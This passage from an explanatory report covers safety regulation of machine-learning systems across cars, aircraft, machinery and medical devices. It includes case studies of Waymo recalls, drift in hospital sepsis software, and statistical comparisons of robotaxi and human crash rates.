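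ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, applies to all industries but is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class against existing safety standards. For the second, those standards are not enough, but other known methods can cover what they miss. For the third, no adequate methods are known. Under the report, scrutiny also depends on what the model is used for, so a model that only suggests test cases needs less than one that decides when to brake. A pedestrian detector would belong in the second class only if its makers could show that their tests and monitors make up for what they cannot learn by inspecting its weights.

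### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted two regulations on cars that do all the driving themselves in at least some conditions. The regulations have largely the same technical content but different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada may turn into national law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

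Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gives the number of parties as 62, so 13 objections would block it. That is unlikely, because more than half the parties voted in June, all in favour. The regulation should therefore take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had announced that it would take effect within about a month of the vote.

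The rules have four main requirements for manufacturers, which *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes from the point of view of Canadian industry.

1. **A safety management system.** The company needs procedures for managing safety from development to the end of the car's life, including its suppliers' work, and auditors must check them.
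2. **A safety case.** The company must show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".
3. **Tests.** Simulation, closed-track tests and drives on real roads must support the case, and the company must show that its simulator is credible.
4. **Reporting in service.** The company must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain.

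Cars must also record safety data and allow the authorities or the company to disable automated driving remotely. The rules assume that cars do not change their behaviour by learning while they drive, so the authority assesses a fixed version of the software.

Most requirements on driving are goals without numbers. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft required the car not to cause a collision, and to try to reduce the severity of any collision it could not avoid. Even without a number, the second requirement would have ruled out Uber's software in Tempe, which braked hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely.

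Some details remain unsettled. A document explaining how to interpret the rules may not be adopted until March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the regulation will probably take effect before then. In October 2026, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack assessment instructions, and assessment instructions that match no requirement, according to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs. The UK also suggested possible new requirements for what a car should do when it expects remote help and none comes. Such a requirement might have reduced the blockages during the San Francisco blackout.

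Japan raised a more basic problem in the same month. Some new driving systems use one model for everything from camera images to driving decisions, and investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's mistake or find its cause. In Tempe, the NTSB could follow each change of label and predicted path in Uber's log, but a single model might leave no such record. Japan proposed identifying the problems first and then deciding whether these systems need their own rules.

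The binding regulation, Regulation No. 185, will not apply in China or the United States, which have the largest robotaxi fleets, because neither country belongs to the agreement behind it. CTV News puts the number of robotaxis in the two countries at 8,000 in 2025. China told the UN working party that it is preparing a national rule based on the template but more detailed, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

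### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and can then sell them without prior approval. NHTSA can investigate later and require a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect, even if it meets every standard.

No federal standard covers how well a car drives itself. A proposed change to the brake standard would remove the requirement for a brake pedal or lever in cars that no human can drive, but keep the limits on stopping distance. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) notes that the standard does not address whether the software brakes at the right moment. A car with Uber's one-second delay could therefore have passed the standard.

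NHTSA relies partly on crash reports to find such problems. Under a standing order, companies must report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. From June to December 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance. Its follow-up contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The reports help, but they reveal a problem only after crashes have started.

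A company needs an exemption if its vehicle doesn't meet an existing standard. Zoox applied for one in September 2025 because its robotaxis have no manual controls and do not comply with parts of eight standards. Any conditions NHTSA set on an exemption used to be permanent. It now plans to attach operating conditions that it can change as the software develops or safety problems appear. This gives the agency some control before and during use, but only over vehicles that need an exemption. A company that adds automated driving to an ordinary car with a steering wheel may not need one.

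A voluntary federal programme called AV STEP would have offered more oversight. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026 after criticism from companies, which indicated that few would take part, and from safety advocates, who thought a voluntary programme was too weak.

NHTSA began work on compulsory performance requirements in March 2026. The UN template will be hard to copy because it relies on a judgement about "unreasonable risk", and US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective. Sidley predicts that the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text as it stands. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that a country should explain in writing if it decides it cannot adopt a template. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. It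 is accepting comments on the topics until July 2027.

States decide who may use their roads, and some require permits. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. It can therefore stop a driverless service much faster than a federal recall might, as it did with Cruise. Other states require less, so the same car may face very different checks in neighboring states.

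These differences matter more for driverless trucks because they often cross borders. States are writing rules for the trucks amid public opposition and lawsuits (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). In May 2026, a US House committee approved a bill that would set federal safety requirements for driverless commercial vehicles and let the federal truck regulator override certain state rules. The bill would also require a human operator on board automated school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials.

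### Aircraft

An aircraft maker needs a certificate from an aviation authority before it can sell a new design. For large airliners, the usual target is that no single failure causes a catastrophe and that each catastrophic failure condition occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Software whose failure could cause a catastrophe has to meet the strictest rules. Engineers must trace the code to requirements and show that tests exercise each condition in the code's decisions.

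Since this doesn't work for a neural network, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed learning assurance. Its first steps resemble those of AMLAS, the method used for SMIRK. For a network that finds the runway in camera images, engineers would define the permitted airports, weather and angles of approach, show that the data cover them, and test the trained network on new images.

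After training, engineers usually have to convert the network to run on an aircraft's computer, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. Rounding errors could shift the network's estimate of where the runway's edge is, so the process also requires engineers to verify the converted network. People who did not train the model should also check the data and the learning process, to guard against the confirmation bias that affects safety cases.

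In its guidance so far, EASA assumes that the model does not change after approval. It also distinguishes systems that assist a pilot from those that share decisions or act more independently, and asks for more evidence as the system's authority grows.

SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, are preparing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 and ED-324. It was still in development in late 2026, according to a passing remark in *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another subject. This fits the standard's slow progress since work began years earlier.

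Aviation has no finished standard for learned components, so it has mostly kept them under the control of people or checked software. In September 2026, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced its first AI system for managing airspace, but human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### Robots and other machines

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a factory, because an arm that is safe handling foam may be dangerous holding a knife. The revision incorporated much of ISO/TS 15066, which gives the formula for protective separation distance.

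Factories can often keep learned models out of the safety functions. A neural network may be used to select which box the arm picks up, while a simple, checked circuit stops the arm if someone crosses a light beam. But if a learned camera system is used to detect when a person is close enough that the robot should slow down, the learned model is part of the safety function.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess those in which machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. This phrase could be read to include or exclude a network that the maker trains once and then freezes. The narrower reading would exempt many systems trained to detect people from outside assessment, although a frozen detector can miss someone just as easily as one that keeps learning.

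Unlike the UN driving rules, the regulation allows machines to learn after sale. The maker's risk assessment must account for later changes in behaviour, and the machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. These limits are easier to guarantee for a robot arm, whose reach is fixed, than for a car on public roads.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements on data, records, human oversight and accuracy for "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in many products that already need outside assessment. Cars and aircraft are mostly exempt because they have their own approval laws. The original deadline for AI in regulated products was August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since entered into force, according to the related news listed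 in ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI-based medical devices before sale. The manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This could discourage manufacturers from improving a learned model, since even retraining it on better data might require a new application.

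If the FDA authorises a company's predetermined change control plan for an AI device, the company can make the changes described in the plan without applying again. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Congress gave the FDA the power to approve such plans in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

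For example, the maker of a retinal screening system might plan to support a new camera. The plan could require the maker to retrain the model on images from that camera, test it on patients from several clinics, and release it only if it still catches at least 87% of people who need a referral. Using the same system to look for a different disease would be outside the plan.

The number of attempts matters as well as the pass mark. Suppose each test includes 198 patients with the disease, as in the IDx-DR trial. A version that really catches only 83% of cases would reach the 87% mark about 6% of the time. If the company retrained ten such versions and tested each on new patients, the chance that at least one passed would be about 45%. A sound plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires the company to record all of them.

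### Flexible and prescriptive rules

The UN driving rules let companies choose how to show that a car is safe. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) welcomes this approach because it doesn't favour any particular technology. CLEPA represents European car suppliers, who benefit from selling different designs, but the argument is sound. A rule that required lidar, for example, would prevent companies from using something better.

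The main objection is that a flexible rule can leave open the hardest question, which is how to judge whether a system is safe. Waymo judged the Santa Monica crash by how quickly its car reacted, while Koopman judged it by how fast the car approached, and both could claim to be applying the UN's benchmark of a competent and careful driver. Two authorities could also disagree about the same evidence, and a company might apply to the more lenient one, since other countries would have to recognise that authority's approval.

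Flexible rules are also harder for the authority to apply. A technician can measure a stopping distance, but judging a safety case with hundreds of claims takes expertise and time. An authority that lacks them may check only that the documents are complete. The motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules but regards them as a beginning, not as proof that the technology is safe. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls for close monitoring of the cars on the road and clear limits on the user's responsibility.

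Prescriptive rules set fixed tests or designs. They are easier to enforce and apply equally to all companies, but they become outdated. For example, US standards require wipers and defoggers so that a driver can see through the windscreen. In a car without a driver, a clean windscreen may be useless, and the standards do nothing to keep the cameras clean. Companies can also tune their software to a known test.

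These objections are good reasons to combine the two approaches. The EU rule on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already requires both performance tests and documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Fixed tests make most sense for dangers that are already known and easy to reproduce, such as a loading school bus or a person under the car after a collision. A safety case can cover situations that nobody has turned into a test. Expert judgement would still be needed, but a car that failed an obvious test could no longer win approval through a persuasive argument.

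### How the four industries compare

The table covers the main rules for each industry as of December 2026. The aircraft entry combines existing certification rules with EASA's guidance on machine learning.

| Industry | Who judges | Evidence | May the model change after approval? | What the maker must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, UN Regulation No. 185 (expected January 2027) | National approval authority | Audited safety management, safety case and tests | Not by learning while driving; updates that affect the approval need further approval | Critical events promptly, and safety data every year |
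| Cars, United States | The maker; some states also issue permits | Compliance with federal standards, none on automated driving behaviour | Yes, unless an exemption or permit limits it | Certain crashes |
| Aircraft, EU | EASA | Safety analysis and tests, with learning assurance for learned parts | Frozen in use; major changes need approval | Potentially unsafe failures and defects, within 72 hours |
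| Machinery, EU (from January 2027) | The maker, or an outside body for self-evolving safety functions | Risk assessment and technical documents | Yes, within the limits assessed beforehand | Machines that present a safety risk |
| Medical devices, United States | FDA, for most AI devices | Performance tests and sometimes clinical trials | Yes, within an authorised plan | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days |

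The industries differ most in how they treat updates. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how carmakers manage their AI, including its data, testing and changes, so that authorities would not have to approve each new model again, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The FDA's approach also avoids repeated applications, but an FDA plan specifies which changes the company may make and what results the new version must achieve. Under the Dutch proposal, a company could follow its procedures carefully, pass the audit and still release a worse model. The proposal would be safer if it also required each update to pass tests that the authority had agreed to in advance.

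## Finding and repairing faults in service

Tests and approvals miss some faults, so a company that runs a fleet has to find and repair them in service, ideally before anyone gets hurt. Waymo's recalls document this work in unusual detail. In the United States, a recall is a legal filing in which a maker reports a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns all its cars and usually repairs them with new software, so it sometimes finishes the repair before it files the recall.

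The work follows a loop:

1. **Report.** Someone notices a problem. It may be the company's own monitoring staff, a police officer, a journalist or a school district with cameras on its buses.
2. **Cause.** Engineers search the fleet's records for similar events and work out what the software did wrong.
3. **Temporary restriction.** The company keeps its cars away from the situation until it has a repair.
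4. **Software change.** Engineers change what the system recognises or how it responds.
5. **Validation.** They test the change on the recorded events and on new ones, and check that it hasn't made something else worse.
6. **Check in service.** They count how often the problem still occurs. If it does, they return to the second step.

At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict where the cars drive, while a Safety Board decides on recalls. The regulator, NHTSA, can demand evidence about every step. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo how it had learned of each incident, what caused it, whether it had taken any cars out of service as a result, and which software changes it planned for the next 120 days. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to turn a count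 of violations into a rate.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software correctly detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but responded wrongly by only slowing the car down and driving on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, gives loss of control as the danger.

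Waymo restricted its cars the same day, decided on a recall four days later and filed it on 6 May for 3,791 vehicles. While it developed a final repair, it narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA replied that the filing lacked the required description of the remedy and told Waymo to submit an amended report.

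A restriction like this is quick and doesn't depend on the software that has just failed, but it only works if someone can predict the flood. A burst water main on a dry day would put a car running the same software in the same situation as on 20 April. The recall is also limited to faster roads, and flooded streets stopped Waymo's San Francisco service in November.

### School buses

The school-bus fault began with a software release that Waymo widely deployed in mid-September 2025. Waymo's software has long had a feature that moves a car out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a loading school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop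 arm was out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | Field Safety Committee approves an urgent software change |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the change on all affected cars |
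| 2 December | Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall for 3,067 vehicles |

The repair made the software prioritize staying stopped for a loading school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. It also argued that the cars could detect and avoid people normally throughout.

NHTSA started from a news report about a car in Atlanta, also on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off. The agency had only this report, but Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA concluded there had probably been earlier cases. It opened an investigation on 17 October.

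In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 school bus passing violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

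Waymo's vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses illegally after the company had finished its recall repair by 17 November 2025. A bus camera in Austin recorded another violation that December, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The NTSB reports two more on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after the repair.

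That finding is weaker evidence against the repair than it seems, because the period after the repair was probably much longer than the period before it. Suppose a fleet had 12 violations in the eight weeks before a repair and 13 in the sixteen school weeks after it. Most of the violations would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate had almost halved. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

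The later violations may also have had other causes. The one on 12 January followed a remote agent's wrong answer, a different fault from the one in the recall. Waymo may therefore have repaired the fault it described even though its cars still passed school buses. The danger to a child crossing the road is the same whatever the cause, so the check in service has to count every violation.

Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If true, this is good evidence of improvement, provided police and school districts were still issuing citations as readily as before. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks, or about 1.7 a week, and at that rate the roughly 20 school weeks since March would have brought more than 30. The claim also implies that the improvement came months after the repair Waymo had called sufficient,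 so later changes presumably contributed.

### Freeway roadworks

Waymo has tried several times to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff handled known closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane.

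NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. Either the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began installing new software on 16 June.

The June repair was broader than the one for school buses. It improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

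Waymo's cars then began entering closed freeway lanes again. They did so eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the recall filing cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day, another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

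California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV said this had happened even after the restrictions and repairs that followed entries in May, and it will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo may still test on freeways with trained staff in the car, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

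Within a week, Waymo had also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. It had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo described the circumstances as unusual and reported no collisions or injuries. It was still working on a remedy at the end of the month, and the cars will stay off freeways until the remedy is ready.

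The other recall concerns how the cars respond to police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. It called both recalls standard steps in its approach to safety.

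### What the repairs changed

| Recall | Vehicles | What went wrong | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Moving out of the way came before waiting | Priorities |
| Flooding, May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars slowed for deep water but didn't stop | Operating limits |
| Roadworks, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars missed closures or ranked other hazards above them | Recognition, priorities, speed and operating procedures |
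| Closed lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Operating limits, with no freeway driving |
| Traffic directed by hand, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars did not always stay stopped for an officer | Response to manual directions |

Operating limits are the easiest change to verify. A car that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, and anyone can check whether it has been on a freeway. But the limits reduce business, and a car that avoids freeways spends more time on streets with pedestrians.

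Waymo used these limits unevenly. It restricted its cars on the day of the flood and on the day after cars entered roadworks in May. For school buses, the filing lists no restriction in the eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the repair. The Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, which is a relevant comparison. But keeping cars off the roads around schools for an hour or two a day would have restricted service much less than keeping them off freeways.

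Changing the priorities among rules is harder to get right, because each rule exists for a reason. Waymo cars held up an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout, so a rule about making way for emergency vehicles is clearly useful. But if engineers require a car to always wait for a stopped school bus, they have to decide what it should do when a fire engine comes up behind the car. Testing either rule alone would miss the conflict. With 20 such rules there are 190 pairs, and each pair can arise on many kinds of road.

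Teaching software to recognize road closures has no natural end point, because crews may mark them with signs, cones, barrels, arrows or parked trucks. Software that handles the ramp signs in Phoenix may still fail at a line of cones in Burlingame. The most useful part of the June repair may therefore have been the instruction to slow down when a car might be in a construction zone. Slowing down can make an entry less dangerous even when the software can't identify the zone with certainty.

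### Checking a repair for a rare event

Waymo reported that it had validated the school-bus repair, but the filing doesn't describe the tests. Replaying the recorded violations with the new software would show whether it handles those cases, but would give little evidence of whether it handles a bus parked at a different angle or prevents violations with other causes.

Counting cases in service is a better check, and for school buses it could have been quick. If the repair had done nothing, Waymo would have expected about 3.4 citations in the next two school weeks. By the formula used earlier for fatal crashes, the chance of having none would have been

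$$e^{-3.4}\approx3\%$$

Two weeks without a violation would therefore have been good evidence that the repair had some effect, but weak evidence that the problem was gone, because a repair that only halved the rate would have had an 18% chance of producing the same result. Citations can arrive weeks after a violation, so Waymo would also need to count violations in its own recordings.

Repairs for rarer problems take much longer to confirm. The flood recall describes a single event. If a fleet averaged one such event a year, it would still have a 37% chance of going a year without one after a repair that did nothing. The chance of going without one would fall to 5% over about three years.

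Entries into roadworks also come in clusters. The 13 entries in the June recall happened on only three dates, and on 18 May seven cars made the same kind of mistake. Cars with the same software tend to respond to the same cones in the same way, so a thousand cars passing one closure safely are not a thousand independent tests. The number of different closures therefore matters more than the number of miles.

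To be 95% confident that the software mishandles fewer than one closure in 500, engineers would need it to encounter about 1,500 different closures without driving into any of them. If a region had 30 new closures a week, this would take 50 weeks. Waymo went back to freeways nine days after it started installing the June software. Simulation and track tests can supply many more closures, but only of the kinds their designers think of.

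This is a good argument for returning in stages. Waymo could first drive past closures in several regions with trained staff on board, as California still allows, and then readmit driverless cars a few at a time. It also has 24 recorded entries from April to November. Its engineers could set some of these aside while working on the next repair, then use them to test it more fairly. The company and the DMV could also agree beforehand on how many new entries would end the trial, so that they don't have to argue about it later.

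### Drift in hospital software

A system can also get worse without an update, because its surroundings change. Engineers call this drift. In 2020, hospitals saw a sudden case in software from Epic Systems, which is best known for electronic medical records. The software warned staff about patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

In a 2021 article in *JAMA Network Open*, Andrew Wong and colleagues compared sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals before and after the first COVID-19 cases arrived. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched the alerts off in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the software was raising too many false alarms. This was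 a temporary restriction like Waymo's, but it was easier because doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves.

A large, sudden jump in the alert rate is easy to detect. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, a 9% alert rate means about 90 alerts a day. If patients were independent, chance would typically move this number up or down by about 9, so 210 alerts would be far outside the normal range. Slow drift is much harder to notice. If the rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point each month, the daily total would grow by only one alert per month, and nobody would see the change without comparing whole months or years.

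A hospital can't tell from the alert rate alone whether the software is wrong. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. To find out, it has to compare the alerts with later diagnoses, which takes staff time that was scarce in April 2020.

In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This should make the model fit each hospital better, but each hospital then has a slightly different model. A test at one hospital no longer shows how well the model works at another, so each hospital has to run its own test and repeat it when its patients change.

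## Crash rates of driverless cars

Recalls show which faults a company has found, but neither recalls nor a crash count alone can show whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*), but its crashes per mile fell because the fleet drove so much further.

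### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers, researchers need to know how far each group drove. Both groups must have driven on similar roads, and both rates must use the same definition of a crash. Until June 2025, US companies had to report almost any contact involving a driverless car, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage.

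About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US car insurers fund.

It also matters whether researchers count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, according to Waymo. A robotaxi company's crash rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the right figure to compare it with is 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the robotaxis look about 1.7 times worse than they are.

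### The Insurance Institute study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) selected a subset of the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024.

| What they kept | Number |
|---|---|
| All records | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, report to the police | 159 |
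| Those involving Waymo cars | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo cars without a driver | 64 |

The three researchers narrowed 736 crashes to 159 by reading each description and judging whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. This addresses both the reporting threshold and unreported human crashes. They ignored the cost of damaged sensors, which can make a light bump expensive, and always included crashes in which an airbag went off.

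Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The count of 64 crashes is partly due to chance. A count of 64 or more would occur only about 2.5% of the time if the true average for that distance were 49, and a count of 64 or fewer would be equally rare if it were 82. The 95% interval is therefore about 49 to 82 crashes, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles, which is 60% to 76% below the human rate.

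The researchers' judgements are a less predictable source of error, but they would have to be wrong very often to change the conclusion. Waymo would have had 203 crashes at the human rate. For its true rate to be that high, the researchers would have had to wrongly discard 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes that they considered too minor.

Fourteen of the 64 crashes injured someone, which is 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. The severity of seven others was unknown. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would still be 72%.

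Other drivers hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. This is some evidence against the worry that cautious robotaxis cause rear-end collisions. But there were only 13 such crashes, so the difference could be due to chance.

The results varied between cities.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
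|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Waymo had too few crashes in Austin to show whether it was safer than human drivers there. It had two, and human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. The 95% interval for two events is 0.2 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could have been far below the human rate or more than three times as high.

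The San Francisco data included enough crashes to suggest that Waymo had a real but smaller advantage over human drivers. However, the figure for human drivers covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, where the streets are probably harder to drive.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a larger comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026.

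| Outcome | Fewer than human drivers | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports to NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight in the human figures to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It doesn't correct the human airbag and serious-injury figures for unreported crashes, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

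Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo developed the method in two peer-reviewed studies. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023) covered 7.1 million miles, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million. Reviewers can check the method but not whether Waymo reported every crash. Waymo would risk penalties by hiding one, and it publishes the data behind its results so that others can repeat the calculation. But even the IIHS study relies on Waymo for its mileage data.

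The 95% reduction implies about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the 95% interval is wide, from about 85% to 99% fewer. Waymo also counts these crashes only if a police report confirms the severity, and it sometimes can't get the report. According to the law firm page *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), the federal file lists four Waymo crashes with serious injuries and hospital treatment between June 2025 and July 2026. Even if Waymo's count left out all four, the total would be about seven, or 88% fewer than with human drivers.

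### Deaths

Reyes lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026.

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A car travelling at extreme speed hit another vehicle, which hit an empty Waymo standing in traffic, according to the company's statement to NBC Bay Area. One person died and seven had injuries.
- **Tempe, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn right. A second car then struck the rider and drove off.
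- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, which touched him at about 5 mph by the company's account. Police found nobody at fault, according to a Forbes report cited by Axios.

These accounts come largely from Waymo and from early police statements, but none suggests that a Waymo started the crash. Who started it doesn't matter when comparing crash rates, because the human figures also include drivers hit by someone else.

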